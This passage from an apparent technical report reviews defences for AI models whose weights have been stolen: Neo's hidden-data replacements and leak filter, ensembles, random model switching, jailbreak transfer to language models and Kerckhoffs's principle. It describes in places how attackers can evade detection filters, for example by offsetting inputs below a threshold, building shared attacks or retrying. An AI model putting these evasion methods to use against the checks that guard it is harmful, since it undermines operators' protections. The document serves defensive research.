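Here $\ell$ is the loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to label $y$. Suppose the leaked version gives the wrong label a probability of 99% and the new version gives it 40%. The losses are 0.01 and 0.92, so the difference is 0.91. For an ordinary photograph, the two probabilities might be 97% and 96%, a difference in loss of only 0.01.

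The developer measures this difference on harmless inputs and sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. The filter then flags any input above the threshold. It usually does not flag attacks that fail on the new version, but these do no harm.

A simplified version of the proof by Shan and colleagues shows why an attacker can't easily avoid detection. Suppose the loss near the attack is a squared error, $(y-(ax+b))^2$, and the new version's $b$ is larger than the leaked version's by $D$. If the attacker finds an input with no error on the leaked version, its error on the new version has magnitude $D$, so the losses differ by $D^2$. A larger $D$ therefore makes the attack easier to detect, and a large enough $D$ makes it fail.

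The attacker could deliberately stop short of the best input. If this leaves an error of $r$ on the leaked version, in the direction of the shift, the difference in loss falls to

$$(D-r)^2-r^2=D^2-2Dr.$$

The difference is zero when $r=D/2$, so an attacker who knew the direction and size of the shift could get past the filter. An attacker who guesses the wrong direction makes the difference larger. This example has only two directions, but a picture has thousands of pixels, so a guess is much less likely to be right.

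### How many leaks Neo survives

Shan and colleagues tested Neo on small photographs (CIFAR10), skin cancer images, faces and ImageNet. They used three standard white-box attacks, PGD, CW and EAD, and the attacker always aimed for a particular wrong label. On average, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked versions and 86.6% on the next version without its filter, so the hidden data alone provided very little protection.

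After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks on every task while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless inputs. When set to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, it still caught at least 98.9% of the attacks.

A persistent thief might steal each replacement too, and then search for inputs that work on all the stolen versions at once. To measure resistance to this, Shan and colleagues introduced the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is the number of leaks a system can survive before attacks on the next version succeed more than 20% of the time. These are the averages for Neo, with 5% of harmless inputs flagged:

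| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Neo eventually fails because an input that works on many versions doesn't fit any one of them unusually well. On CIFAR10, the loss difference for PGD attacks fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. If a leaked version is certain of the wrong label, a difference of 1.62 means that the new version gives that label a probability of about 20%, and a difference of 0.60 means about 55%. After seven leaks, the filter caught only 81% of the attacks.

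Unusually, Neo did better against stronger attacks. Its NBR rose when the attacker could change the picture more, because the attacker's more thorough search fits the leaked versions more closely. PGD was the hardest attack for Neo to stop, although CW and EAD are generally more powerful.

A system with an NBR of 7 can still be unsafe after seven leaks. Shan and colleagues justify the 20% limit partly by arguing that ordinary classifiers already make mistakes at close to that rate on some tasks, and that an attacker would need about five attempts to succeed. But some attackers can try five times or more, and an agency that worries about a single hostile document would want a much lower limit, which Neo would reach after fewer leaks.

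A false alarm rate of 5% is about ten times the rate at which Blacklight, the detector of repeated queries, flagged harmless text. With no false alarms, Neo's average NBR against PGD was still at least 4.1, and it reached 7.0 when the filter was allowed to flag 4% of harmless inputs.

Neo also gets slower with every leak, because the filter has to run all the leaked versions on each input. After seven leaks, classifying a small photograph took 35 milliseconds instead of 5, and an ImageNet picture took 91 instead of 13. Running the versions on separate processors would reduce the wait but not the total amount of computation.

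### Attackers who know how Neo works

A fair test of the filter needs attackers who know about it. Shan and colleagues assumed that the thief had everything on the server, including the leaked versions, their filters and the GAN, as well as a tenth of the original training data. The thief did not have the hidden data or the new version. The researchers tried seven adaptive attacks, mostly based on PGD.

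Some of these attacks looked for inputs that fit the leaked versions less closely, but such inputs often don't fool the new version. In one attack, the thief aimed for a point slightly away from the best one, at a distance calculated from the filter's threshold. Fewer than 36% of the resulting inputs fooled the new version, and 37% of those also got past the filter, so at most about 13% did both. Altering the picture at random during the search, which also makes the attack fit less closely, reduced Neo's NBR by 0.4 to 1.0.

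Other attacks modified the leaked versions, as a thief might to prepare for unseen fine-tuning. Deleting some of the weights and retraining on the thief's small dataset lowered the NBR to about 5.5. But when the thief deleted 30% or more of the weights, the NBR rose again, because the altered copies were too different from the new version for attacks to transfer.

In the most damaging attack, the attacker tried to make a leaked version forget its hidden data, then trained it on new hidden data from the same GAN. Against PGD on CIFAR10, this reduced the NBR from 7.1 to 5.4. For skin cancer, it instead increased the number of leaks Neo could survive.

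These losses are fairly small, but the attackers made only one altered copy of each leaked version. The studies of home-made variants suggest that a thief could do better with many copies that differ from one another in realistic ways. Shan and colleagues also expect that someone could design stronger attacks than theirs.

### Choosing the hidden data

Neo picks its hidden data at random. Ding and colleagues instead choose hidden data that make the new version itself harder to attack, so that it relies less on the filter.

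A simple case is a classifier that separates two categories with a straight line. Any line misclassifies some inputs, and an attack has to use one of these. If two versions have lines that slope in opposite directions and cross at a suitable point, no input can fool both in the way the attacker wants. If the hidden data is chosen at random, there is a 50% chance that the lines slope the same way and share many weaknesses. Later versions can't avoid all the earlier weaknesses, so some attacks will transfer. In one worked example, the upper bound on the share of attacks that transfer rises from zero with two versions to about 0.4 with eight.

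Deep networks are too complicated for this calculation, so Ding and colleagues make many candidates and test them. For each candidate, they pick a point in the original model's feature space that is close to a category but outside its normal range. They then alter 2,000 GAN-generated pictures until the model's features for them are close to that point, and add some of these pictures to the training data under the label they want to protect. Using a single point gives a strong push in one direction, whereas pushes from several points might partly cancel out.

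After training 50 candidates in this way, they build attacks on all the leaked versions and deploy the candidate that the fewest attacks succeed against. They repeat the process after the next leak.

Attacks built on a single version rarely transferred. The average was 19% on CIFAR10, 13% on skin cancer and 2% on faces. But a thief with several versions did far better. This table shows how often PGD attacks built on all the earlier CIFAR10 versions succeeded against the next one:

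| Version under attack | Leaked versions | Without a filter | With Neo's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 7 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 75.2% | 22.5% |

The average for single versions therefore understates the risk from a thief who has all seven leaked versions. If the thief built a separate attack on each version, and each attack had an independent 19% chance of working, there would be a 77% chance that at least one worked. Searching on all seven versions together gives the thief almost the same chance with a single input. If the thief sends only inputs that work on every leaked version, the success rate on the eighth version is slightly higher, at 84%, or 28% with the filter.

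With random hidden data, 99.93% of the attacks succeeded against the eighth version without a filter and 56.14% with one. Choosing the hidden data clearly helped. But the random-data results also raise doubts about the NBR of about 7 that Shan and colleagues reported for random hidden data on CIFAR10, since their filter caught 81% of PGD attacks after the same number of leaks.

Some disagreement is understandable because the two teams trained their classifiers differently, and Ding and colleagues protected only one of the ten labels in their main experiment. If we apply the 20% limit to the table, even the carefully chosen versions survive only about four leaks with a filter and one without. A developer should repeat the test on its own model before relying on a published NBR.

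Protecting more labels also made the model harder to defend. With three protected labels instead of one, the attack success rate against the eighth version rose from 75% to 86% without the filter, and from 22.5% to 27% with it.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

A developer can also get replacements by training a set of models together so that attacks on one rarely work on the others. Researchers developed these sets, called ensembles, to run at the same time and combine their answers, but a developer could deploy one model at a time and keep the rest in reserve.

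*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that finds a weakness in one model and trains the others not to share it. For example, the method might slightly alter a picture of a ship until one model's internal features resemble those it computes for a dog, although a person would still see a ship. The method then trains the other models to label the picture as a ship, so they learn not to depend on the features that fooled the first. It repeats this with each model in turn, until every model has learned from the weaknesses of all the others.

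Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE nearly eliminates the transfer of attacks between models in the ensemble. Yet Ding and colleagues cite a 79% transfer rate between members of a five-model DVERGE ensemble. The two results may come from attacks of different strength, and a thief would presumably use a strong one.

TRS, another ensemble method, makes the models' gradients less similar and each model's loss surface smoother. It builds on Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer more easily when gradients are aligned. But when Shan and colleagues used TRS models as replacements, the models' average NBR was only 0.1 to 0.9. None of the other alternatives they tested averaged more than 1.8, even when each version had a randomly chosen architecture.

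Neo did much better, but largely because it has a filter. Without the filter, 86.6% of attacks worked on its new version after one leak, which would give it an NBR of zero. It would be useful to know how TRS models perform with the same kind of filter. When Ding and colleagues compared models without the filter, their chosen versions resisted attacks better than TRS models or models with new seeds or reordered data.

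Ensembles are also an awkward source of replacements. The developer has to decide how many models to train before knowing how many will leak, and can't easily add another later. Training eight TRS models on CIFAR10 took over 100 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 29 minutes for 50 hidden-data candidates.

In PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, the developer trains a single model on attacks built in advance on known source models. Under the strongest transfer attack on CIFAR10, it was 89% accurate, compared with 66.7% for TRS and 59.6% for DVERGE, both combined with adversarial training. On ImageNet, it scored 63% under attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and 78.6% on normal images, about two points below an undefended model.

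After a leak, the developer could train a replacement against attacks generated from the leaked version. It would need other sources of attacks too, because Sitawarin and colleagues got the best results with source models from four kinds of training, and leaving out one kind lowered accuracy under attack by up to 32 points. One model trained against four sources also did better than a random choice among four specialists, each trained against one source. The single model scored at least 90% against each source, whereas the random choice could guarantee an average of only 73%.

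PubDef also takes fairly little compute to train. The developer can build the attacks once and reuse them, so 50 training passes take about as much compute as 26 passes of ordinary adversarial training.

But PubDef assumes that the attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, which doesn't fit someone with stolen weights and a few graphics processors. PubDef also offers no protection if the replacement leaks, since a white-box attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. The developer would then have to train another model against attacks on both leaked versions, and nobody has published an NBR for a sequence of such replacements.

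### Noticing the leak

All of these methods work only after the developer learns of the theft. Ding and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because companies can monitor access to their servers and trace suspicious errors back to the model. But a careful thief might leave no trace on the server and attack only once or twice. Until the developer notices, the thief has the exact weights of the deployed model, and attacks on leaked versions succeeded 97.2% of the time.

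A developer could replace its model regularly and include every retired version in the filter, whether or not it knows of a leak. The filter would then recognize attacks built on a version whose theft went unnoticed. This would take more computation and put more models at risk. Neo's filter needs the old versions on the server, so a thief could take all of them in the first break-in. In the CIFAR10 experiments, going from one leaked version to seven raised the attacks' success rate without a filter from 7% to 75%.

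Shan and colleagues considered a filter that doesn't need the old versions. It would search near each input for a point with lower loss and use that to estimate how closely the attack fitted a leaked model. They rejected this design because it needs several gradient calculations per input and depends on assumptions that may not always hold.

### Keeping the data secret

Neo's developer moves the training data and hidden data to an offline server after deploying each version, because a thief who had both could train a close copy of the new version and use it to build attacks. The thief could not realistically guess the hidden data, since Shan and colleagues estimate that their GAN can produce at least $2^{512}$ usable groups of pictures. Theft by an insider is a much greater danger.

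Replacing the model also works only if the thief doesn't learn too much from the new version's answers. Neo is designed for attackers who can make a limited number of queries, and it relies on other defences, such as Blacklight, to stop longer searches. An agency on a closed network meets this condition better than a public service does. It also better fits Neo's assumption that the thief can't get a very similar model elsewhere. That assumption may hold for a hospital's private classifier, but it is less likely to hold for a system derived from a public language model.

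### The cost of replacement versions

Making one more version with hidden data takes about as much computation as training the model again. The hidden data added almost nothing to the time for each pass through the data on CIFAR10, but nearly doubled it on the other two tasks.

Most of the expense comes from the pool of 50 candidates. Multiplying the reported times by the number of passes gives these totals on a single graphics processor:

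| Task | One original model | Pool of 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 12 minutes | 10 hours |
| Skin cancer | 32 minutes | 46 hours |
| Faces | 21 minutes | 30 hours |

A hospital could easily find the resources to do this for a small classifier. But Ding and colleagues did not have enough to test their method on ImageNet, which is tiny compared with the data used to train a modern language model.

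One recommendation is to train replacements in advance, so that the developer can switch as soon as it discovers a leak. This would suit an agency that needs weeks to approve a new model. The replacements would have to stay on a separate system, or a thief could take them along with the live model. The developer should also wait until after the leak to choose which replacement to deploy, when it knows which versions the thief has.

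### What might carry over to language models

Repeating Neo's procedure on a frontier language model would mean pretraining it from scratch after every leak. A developer would be much more likely to fine-tune a new version from the same base, perhaps with secret, unrelated prompts and answers as hidden data. But that replacement would inherit most of the internal computation that the thief can study. PGP-Guard, the secret rearrangement of weights that Tan and colleagues tested, is a related idea for language models, but 26% of attacks still succeeded against it, which would exceed Neo's 20% limit.

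*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better from one model to another when they are strong on the first model and when the two models represent text similarly. A useful replacement for a leaked model would therefore have to represent text differently without doing its normal work worse. Light fine-tuning is unlikely to change the representations enough.

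*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) comes closest to testing a replacement language model. It reports that attack text built on a Llama 3 model with extra training to resist planted instructions worked 63.9% of the time on a Llama 3.1 model with a newer version of the same defence. Attack text built on models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen, never worked on that target. This is only one target, but it suggests that an agency would be safer switching to another developer's model than to the next version of the stolen one.

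Neo's filter might be easier to adapt than its training method. The new model would write an answer, and the leaked model would calculate its own probability of writing the same one. This takes less computing than having the leaked model write its own answer. If the answer was much more likely under the leaked model than under the new one, the filter would flag the request. An attack that forces a particular opening, as GCG does, might well produce this gap. In a long answer, though, ordinary differences in wording could hide it, so the filter might have to focus on the first few words.

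Such a filter would probably do worse against jailbreaks in ordinary language. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared GCG with PAIR, which produces readable prompts. PAIR prompts built on the open model Vicuna transferred better than GCG prompts to every other model in the test except GPT-3.5, probably because they exploit weaknesses that many models share. Such attacks may fit the leaked and new models about equally well, leaving little difference for the filter to detect.

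A developer could also use the leaked model to screen prompts for its replacement. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates a similar defense, in which small language models screen prompts before the main model receives them. Prompts that jailbreak a large model sometimes work on a much smaller one too, so a harmful answer from the small model would be a warning. If the leaked model did the screening, the thief would need an input that fails on the copy they hold but works on the replacement, and they could not test for that offline. Nobody seems to have tried using a leaked model this way, and it would miss any attack whose effect on the old model looks harmless, such as a summary that leaves out a clause.

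A thief who can query the replacement, as anyone can on a public service, might be able to undo much of its protection by gradually training the stolen model to imitate the replacement's answers. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks built on the source then transferred better to the target. Such prompts would look like normal use, so a filter that searches for attacks would be unlikely to block them.

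## Does switching between models at random help?

Even before a leak, a developer could run several models and choose one at random for each request. A thief then can't know which model will read a hostile document. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the thief can find one input that fools all the models.

Switching between models at random is based on an idea from network security called moving-target defence. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) gives the example of computers that keep changing their network addresses so that attack traffic goes to the wrong place. If a system never changes, attackers can study it for as long as they like. However, an old address is useless to attackers once the computer has a new one, while an attack on one model often works on another that does the same job.

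### A game with three models

Suppose an agency has three models and a thief has copies of all of them. The thief can build an attack for one model, and that attack works 90% of the time on that model and 25% of the time on each of the others. Or the thief can use all three models to search for a single attack that works 60% of the time on each.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Random choice |
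|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized on A | 90% | 25% | 25% | 47% |
| Specialized on B | 25% | 90% | 25% | 47% |
| Specialized on C | 25% | 25% | 90% | 47% |
| Shared | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the agency always uses model A and the thief knows it, the best attack works 90% of the time. If the agency instead picks one of the three models at random with equal odds, each specialized attack works 47% of the time, so the thief does better with the shared attack, which works 60% of the time. Changing the odds can't lower that 60%, because the shared attack works equally well on every model.

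Two models would have been enough to bring the attacker's success rate down to 60%, since a specialized attack would then average 57.5%. To get below 60%, the developer needs models with fewer weaknesses in common, perhaps by training them so that attacks on one rarely work on the others. If the shared attack worked only 30% of the time, specialized attacks would be the attacker's best option, and adding models would help. With ten models, a specialized attack would average 31.5%.

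### Retries

Against a single attempt, secretly picking one model and keeping it would protect the agency as well as switching at random. The two policies differ when the thief can try again.

Take an input that always works on model A and never on the others. If the agency redraws the model for every request, the thief can simply resend the input. The chance that at least one of $n$ copies works is

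$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n,$$

which is 70% after three attempts, 87% after five and 98% after ten. If the agency has secretly settled on one model, the chance stays at one in three however often the thief sends the same input. But a thief with a different input for each model is certain to succeed within three attempts against the fixed choice, compared with 70% if the agency redraws.

The shared attack is more dangerous under either policy. If each new shared input has an independent 60% chance of working, at least one of three will work 94% of the time. Choosing models at random makes an attack less reliable. This helps most when the thief can send only one document and never learns what happened to it, and much less when the thief can keep trying.

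Choosing a model at random for each request can also help when an attack has to succeed several times in a row. Some AI systems carry out a task in steps and send the model a separate request for each one. If the thief has to control three consecutive steps, an input that works on only one of three models has about a 4% chance of success. If controlling any one of those steps is enough, the chance is about 70%.

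### Choosing among known models

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) tested switching at random between image classifiers. The attacker knows all the networks and how often the developer uses each. The developer calculates the probabilities of using each network that work best against this attacker, while also accounting for accuracy on normal images.

With three networks that recognize handwritten digits, the best attack on any single network fooled it 88% to 98% of the time. Choosing a network at random with equal odds reduced the best attack's success rate to 76%, and choosing with calculated odds reduced it to about 70%. With six ImageNet networks, the best attack succeeded 78% of the time against the most resistant network and 58% against a random choice with calculated odds.

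These gains are modest because the networks shared many weaknesses. The three networks that classified digits had quite different designs, but attacks built on one still fooled a different one 25% to 76% of the time.

The attacker in these tests also never looked for a single input that fools all the models. Each attack came from one network, so the tests omit the kind of case shown in the last row of the table above. Song and colleagues point out that, with only three to six known candidates, an attacker might well find such an input. Protection against a thief who has the whole set is therefore probably weaker than these figures suggest.

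### When one good model is better

Let $s_i(u)$ be the success rate of attack $u$ on model $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the developer uses that model. Then

$$\max_u\sum_i p_i\,s_i(u)\ \le\ \sum_i p_i\,\max_u s_i(u).$$

The left side is the success of the best attack on the random mix. The right side is the success the attacker would have if they knew which model would be drawn each time and used the best attack against it. So choosing a model at random is never less robust than the models are on average, but it can be less robust than always using the best one.

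This happened when Sengupta and colleagues used digit classifiers with adversarial training. The best attacks on the three networks worked 20%, 37% and 40% of the time, an average of 32%. The best attack on an equal mix of the three worked about 23% of the time, so the agency would have done better to use the first network alone. Based on the paper's success rates, using the first network about 60% of the time and the second for the rest would lower that to 16%. But one of the attacks was tested on only 20 images, so these differences could easily be due to chance. In the PubDef experiments, too, one well-trained model beat a random choice among four specialists.

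*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) also gives a theoretical argument for randomness. It models a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs. If the attacker knows the classifier, they change only inputs near its boundary, pushing them just across. The developer's best response is to relabel the strip where those inputs land, since most inputs there now come from the other side. But this creates a new boundary, and the attacker adapts to it. The cycle never ends, so no fixed classifier is best against every attack.

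Pinot and colleagues also show that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, add that if attacker and defender can both randomize, the game between them always has approximate equilibria, in which neither can gain much by changing strategy. These results show that a good mixture exists, but a developer still has to find it.

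Measuring how well a mixture resists attack is difficult. On CIFAR10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a version of the PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that PGD can fail to find an attack on a random mixture of linear classifiers even when one exists.

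For example, an attacker might be able to fool one classifier by pushing an input in one direction and a second classifier by pushing it in the opposite direction. A search that follows the average gradient fails because the two pushes cancel out, even though a push in either direction would work half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that avoids this flaw for linear classifiers, then used it on deep networks. Across five network designs on CIFAR10, random mixes were more vulnerable to this attack than a single adversarially trained network. The 55% from Pinot and colleagues may be too high for the same reason.

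### Making models the thief doesn't have

A developer could instead keep generating new models. The fMTD system by Song and colleagues is close to the theft scenario, because they assume that attackers have obtained the factory model and its training data, perhaps from an insider. The system is for devices such as cars that recognize road signs. Each car makes its own set of models:

1. It adds random noise to the factory model's weights.
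2. It retrains the result on the original data until accuracy stops improving.
3. It repeats this, normally until it has 20 models.

All the models then classify each image, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the models disagree, the system treats the image as a possible attack. So fMTD changes the models but doesn't choose among them at random.

Attacks built on the factory model fooled a single newly trained model 7% of the time for digits and traffic signs, and 17% for CIFAR10. With suitable settings, the full system gave the right answer on 98% of attacks on CIFAR10 and traffic signs. When it could also ask a driver to classify suspicious signs, it was right nearly every time, but it also asked about 4% of harmless signs.

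A determined thief could probably do better than the attackers in these tests. The attacks changed each picture just enough to fool the factory model, and Song and colleagues found that larger changes transferred to other models more often. The attacks were also built using the factory model alone. A thief who knows the method and has the data could make 20 similar models and search for an input that works on all of them.

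*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) goes further by regularly replacing the whole set of models. It makes ten models from a base model, using random noise and differently rotated or shifted training images. Some of the models also get adversarial training. The most confident model answers each query. In the experiments, a new set replaced the old one after every 1,000 queries. The white-box attacker had the base model but none of the ten.

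Morphence's results depended heavily on the attack. Against CW attacks on CIFAR10, its accuracy was 41% to 45%, compared with 1% for a single adversarially trained model. Against a simpler attack that takes one step along the gradient, its accuracy was 36% to 39%, about the same as the single model's 37%. In later tests with PGD, its accuracy was about 10%, below the single model's 14%.

Renewing the models also gave limited protection. Amich and Eshete built attacks by querying the first set of models, then tried the successful ones on later sets. For digits, only 13% still worked, but for CIFAR10, 79% did. The new models had different weights but were made from the same base model by the same procedure, so they kept most of the same weaknesses. A developer who makes every replacement from a checkpoint that has been stolen could have the same problem.

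*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) made a more effective change by adding a detector that sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained models and normal ones to the rest. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR10 rose to 28% or 52%, depending on the detector's sensitivity, but the more sensitive setting reduced accuracy on normal images from 83% to 79%. The improvement came from sending inputs to the right model, since the original system had sent nearly all the PGD inputs to models without adversarial training. The white-box attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so an adaptive attacker might get past it.

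### Tests on malware detectors

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four of these designs on malware classifiers: MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD (which has the same design as fMTD) and StratDef, which chooses among models of deliberately different types. None of the attackers had any of the weights. Some had the training data, while others could only send queries.

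The attackers trained four surrogate models of different types and kept only attacks that worked on at least three of them. When the surrogates learned from the target's answers, the transfer rate reached 96% on two collections of Android software. It peaked at 42% on a Windows collection, where the attackers could add features to a program but not remove any. So attackers can often defeat a defense that switches between models at random without stealing any weights.

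Some of the moving-target defenses rarely changed their behavior. An attack that worked once on MTDeep, DeepMTD or Morphence worked again on all 100 repeats. MTDeep's calculated best strategy was to use a single model all the time, and DeepMTD's answers almost never varied. Morphence stayed the same until it reached its query limit, which Rashid and Such could estimate by sending one input thousands of times. An attacker who knows the limit can finish before the next change.

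StratDef did vary its answers. Attacks that transferred to it had an average repeat rate of 95% on one Android collection, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows collection. Transfer attacks also generally succeeded least often against StratDef, at a rate below 1% on one of the Android collections. But attackers who refined their inputs with queries still beat it fairly often.

Rashid and Such recommend using models of different types and changing them on a schedule that users can't influence. They also suggest adding a way to detect repeated queries, because changing models doesn't reveal that an attack is under way.

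### Stolen models and secret ones

These studies make very different assumptions about what the attacker has:

| Design or study | How the system answers | What the attacker has | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | One network, chosen at random | All the networks and the odds | Which network answers |
| fMTD | Majority of up to 20 models | Factory model, training data and method | The models made on the device |
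| Morphence and Morphence-2.0, white-box tests | The most confident model | Base model | The current set of models |
| Rashid and Such | Four different designs | Training data, or answers to queries | All the weights |

If the thief has every model, the only thing they don't know is which one will be picked, and that doesn't matter if one attack works on all of them. If the thief doesn't have the models in use, the protection depends on how well attacks built on the stolen weights transfer to those models, as it does whenever a stolen model is replaced.

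An agency that knows which models have leaked should stop using them. In the three-model game, suppose the thief has A and B but not C, and no attack works on C more than 25% of the time. Using only C limits the thief to that rate, while choosing at random among all three with equal probability lets an attack specialized on A succeed 47% of the time.

Choosing a model at random makes more sense when the agency doesn't know what the thief has. A thief who learns that an agency always uses one model needs to steal only that one. If the agency switches among three at random, the thief has to steal more models or accept a lower success rate. Random switching helps in this way only if the developer stores the models separately.

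### Language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers or malware detectors, so they don't show how well random switching would protect a language model from someone who has its weights. But the evidence on jailbreaks suggests it would often be easy to find one attack that works across the models.

Switching among several fine-tuned versions of one stolen checkpoint might not help much, since most of the reliable jailbreaks in Chang and colleagues' experiments also worked on sibling models. Models from different developers should share fewer weaknesses, although Tan and colleagues' improved search often produced prompts that worked on those too.

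### Consistency, testing and approval

With random switching, the same document can get different answers on different days. Two people who submit identical applications could be treated differently, and staff would find it harder to reproduce a mistake. The agency would at least have to record which model answered each request. It could also use a secret key and the document's text to choose the model, so that identical documents always go to the same one. The thief could then no longer reach a different model by resending the same document, but could still try by making a small edit.

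Switching at random may also reduce accuracy. If networks were picked with the probabilities that Sengupta and colleagues calculated for a system under constant attack, their ImageNet mix would classify about 92% of normal images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the best single network.

Choosing one model per request takes no more computation than always using the same model, but the agency has to keep all the models ready. fMTD needs several models to answer each request. Stopping once enough models agreed cut its running time to between 20% and 50% of the time needed to run all 20. Making 20 traffic-sign models took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer, which is feasible for a car but a poor guide to how much computation a large language model would need.

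Testing and approval would probably be the greatest obstacle for a government. Three models need three sets of tests, and every update adds another. If GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users each sent one query a day, replacing the models every 1,000 queries would require 1,700 new sets of ten models daily. Even with a longer interval, officials couldn't examine each model, so they would have to approve the process that generates the models and rely on automatic checks. fMTD checks accuracy on ordinary images, which wouldn't reveal a new weakness to attack.

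An agency could more realistically switch among a few models it has already approved. GenAI.mil has the beginnings of such a set, with models from three developers, but a custom agent that works well with only one model would have to keep using it.

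## Can a secret modification be relied on?

A developer that secretly modifies a model hopes that attacks built from a stolen older checkpoint will fail on the new version. Security engineers usually distrust protection that depends on this kind of secrecy. Their reasons go back to nineteenth-century military ciphers, whose designers had to assume that the enemy would capture some of the equipment.

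### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The famous one is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the codebooks, tables and machines, which many people had to carry and which the army could lose in any battle. He did not include the key, the word or number that correspondents agree on to scramble and unscramble their messages.

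He also required that correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this requirement. It matters because a system can safely be public only if the part that stays secret is easy to replace.

The mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle more briefly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, because designers should expect an enemy to find out eventually. For Shannon, a secrecy system is a set of possible ways to scramble a message, and the key selects one. A set with only one member provides no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse the scrambling.

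In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, provided the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot learn it by querying the system.

### The argument that secret fine-tuning is obscurity

The objection to secret fine-tuning goes like this:

1. Fine-tuning protects a model from a thief only while the thief doesn't know what the developer did.
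2. The thief will eventually find out, because staff change jobs, documents leak and developers publish their methods.
3. Once the thief knows, they can make similar variants and build attacks that work on them.
4. Secret fine-tuning will therefore stop protecting the model, and nobody should rely on it.

A developer could replace the model often, so that each modification has to stay secret for only a short time. This protects an agency less if it keeps one variant for 18 months and runs it in many offices, because an attack that works in one office should work in the others. Kerckhoffs raised a similar problem with weak ciphers. He rejected the argument that military orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message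 that uses the same key.

A better answer to the objection is that the method doesn't have to be secret if its result is. A developer could publish its whole procedure, including a random draw, and keep only the outcome of the draw secret. Neo's hidden data and PGP-Guard's rearranged weights both fit this description. A thief who knows the procedure could make similar variants, but wouldn't know which one the agency runs. The outcome of the draw would act as a key, which the developer could replace after a leak by drawing again.

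This answer is sound in principle. How much protection it gives depends on whether a modified model does the job of a real key.

### How many bits a model version is worth

Cryptographers measure the size of a key in bits. If all $n$ possibilities are equally likely, the key has $\log_2 n$ bits. A developer that picks one of 100 prepared versions at random therefore has a key of

$$\log_2 100\approx 6.6\text{ bits}.$$

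Modern encryption keys usually have 128 or 256 bits. Even 6.6 bits is too generous, because it assumes that each attack works on only one version. If the thief finds an attack that works on 40 of the 100, it has a 40% chance of working on the version in use, and the thief never has to learn which version that is. If $q$ is the chance that an attack works on the deployed version, a fairer count is

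$$b=\log_2\frac{1}{q},$$

which gives 1.3 bits when $q$ is 40%. The table applies this formula to transfer results from earlier sections.

| How the deployed model differs from the thief's | Attacks that still work | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neo, with new hidden data but no filter | 86.6% | 0.2 |
| Same base model, post-training examples in a new order | 75.0% | 0.4 |
| New pretraining run on the same data | 60.9% | 0.7 |
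| Chat model fine-tuned after PGP-Guard's rearrangement | 26% | 1.9 |

The ranking is only rough because the studies measured success in different ways. The percentages are also averages over many attacks, so a thief who can pick out the best attacks would face fewer bits of protection.

Having more possible versions of a model helps only if attacks don't transfer between them. Neo's picture generator could supply at least $2^{512}$ different groups of hidden pictures, as many as there are 512-bit keys, but the hidden data alone made the thief's attacks only slightly less likely to work.

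A model that is nearly the right one is still very useful to a thief, so the thief doesn't have to guess the whole model, whereas with good encryption a key that is wrong in one place is as useless as a random guess. Some old ciphers had a similar weakness. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, so there are $26!$ possible keys, or about 88 bits. But Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of scrambled English are enough to determine the message. Kerckhoffs solved an eight-word example without having to guess the whole key at once. He found the letter that stood for E and then worked out the others word by word.

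### How fast the key can change

Changing a model's secret modification takes much longer than changing an encryption key, which a web browser and a server can do in a fraction of a second. A new modification requires a training run, a round of tests and often an official approval. The earlier estimate for a government cloud was 72 to 92 days, not counting the training.

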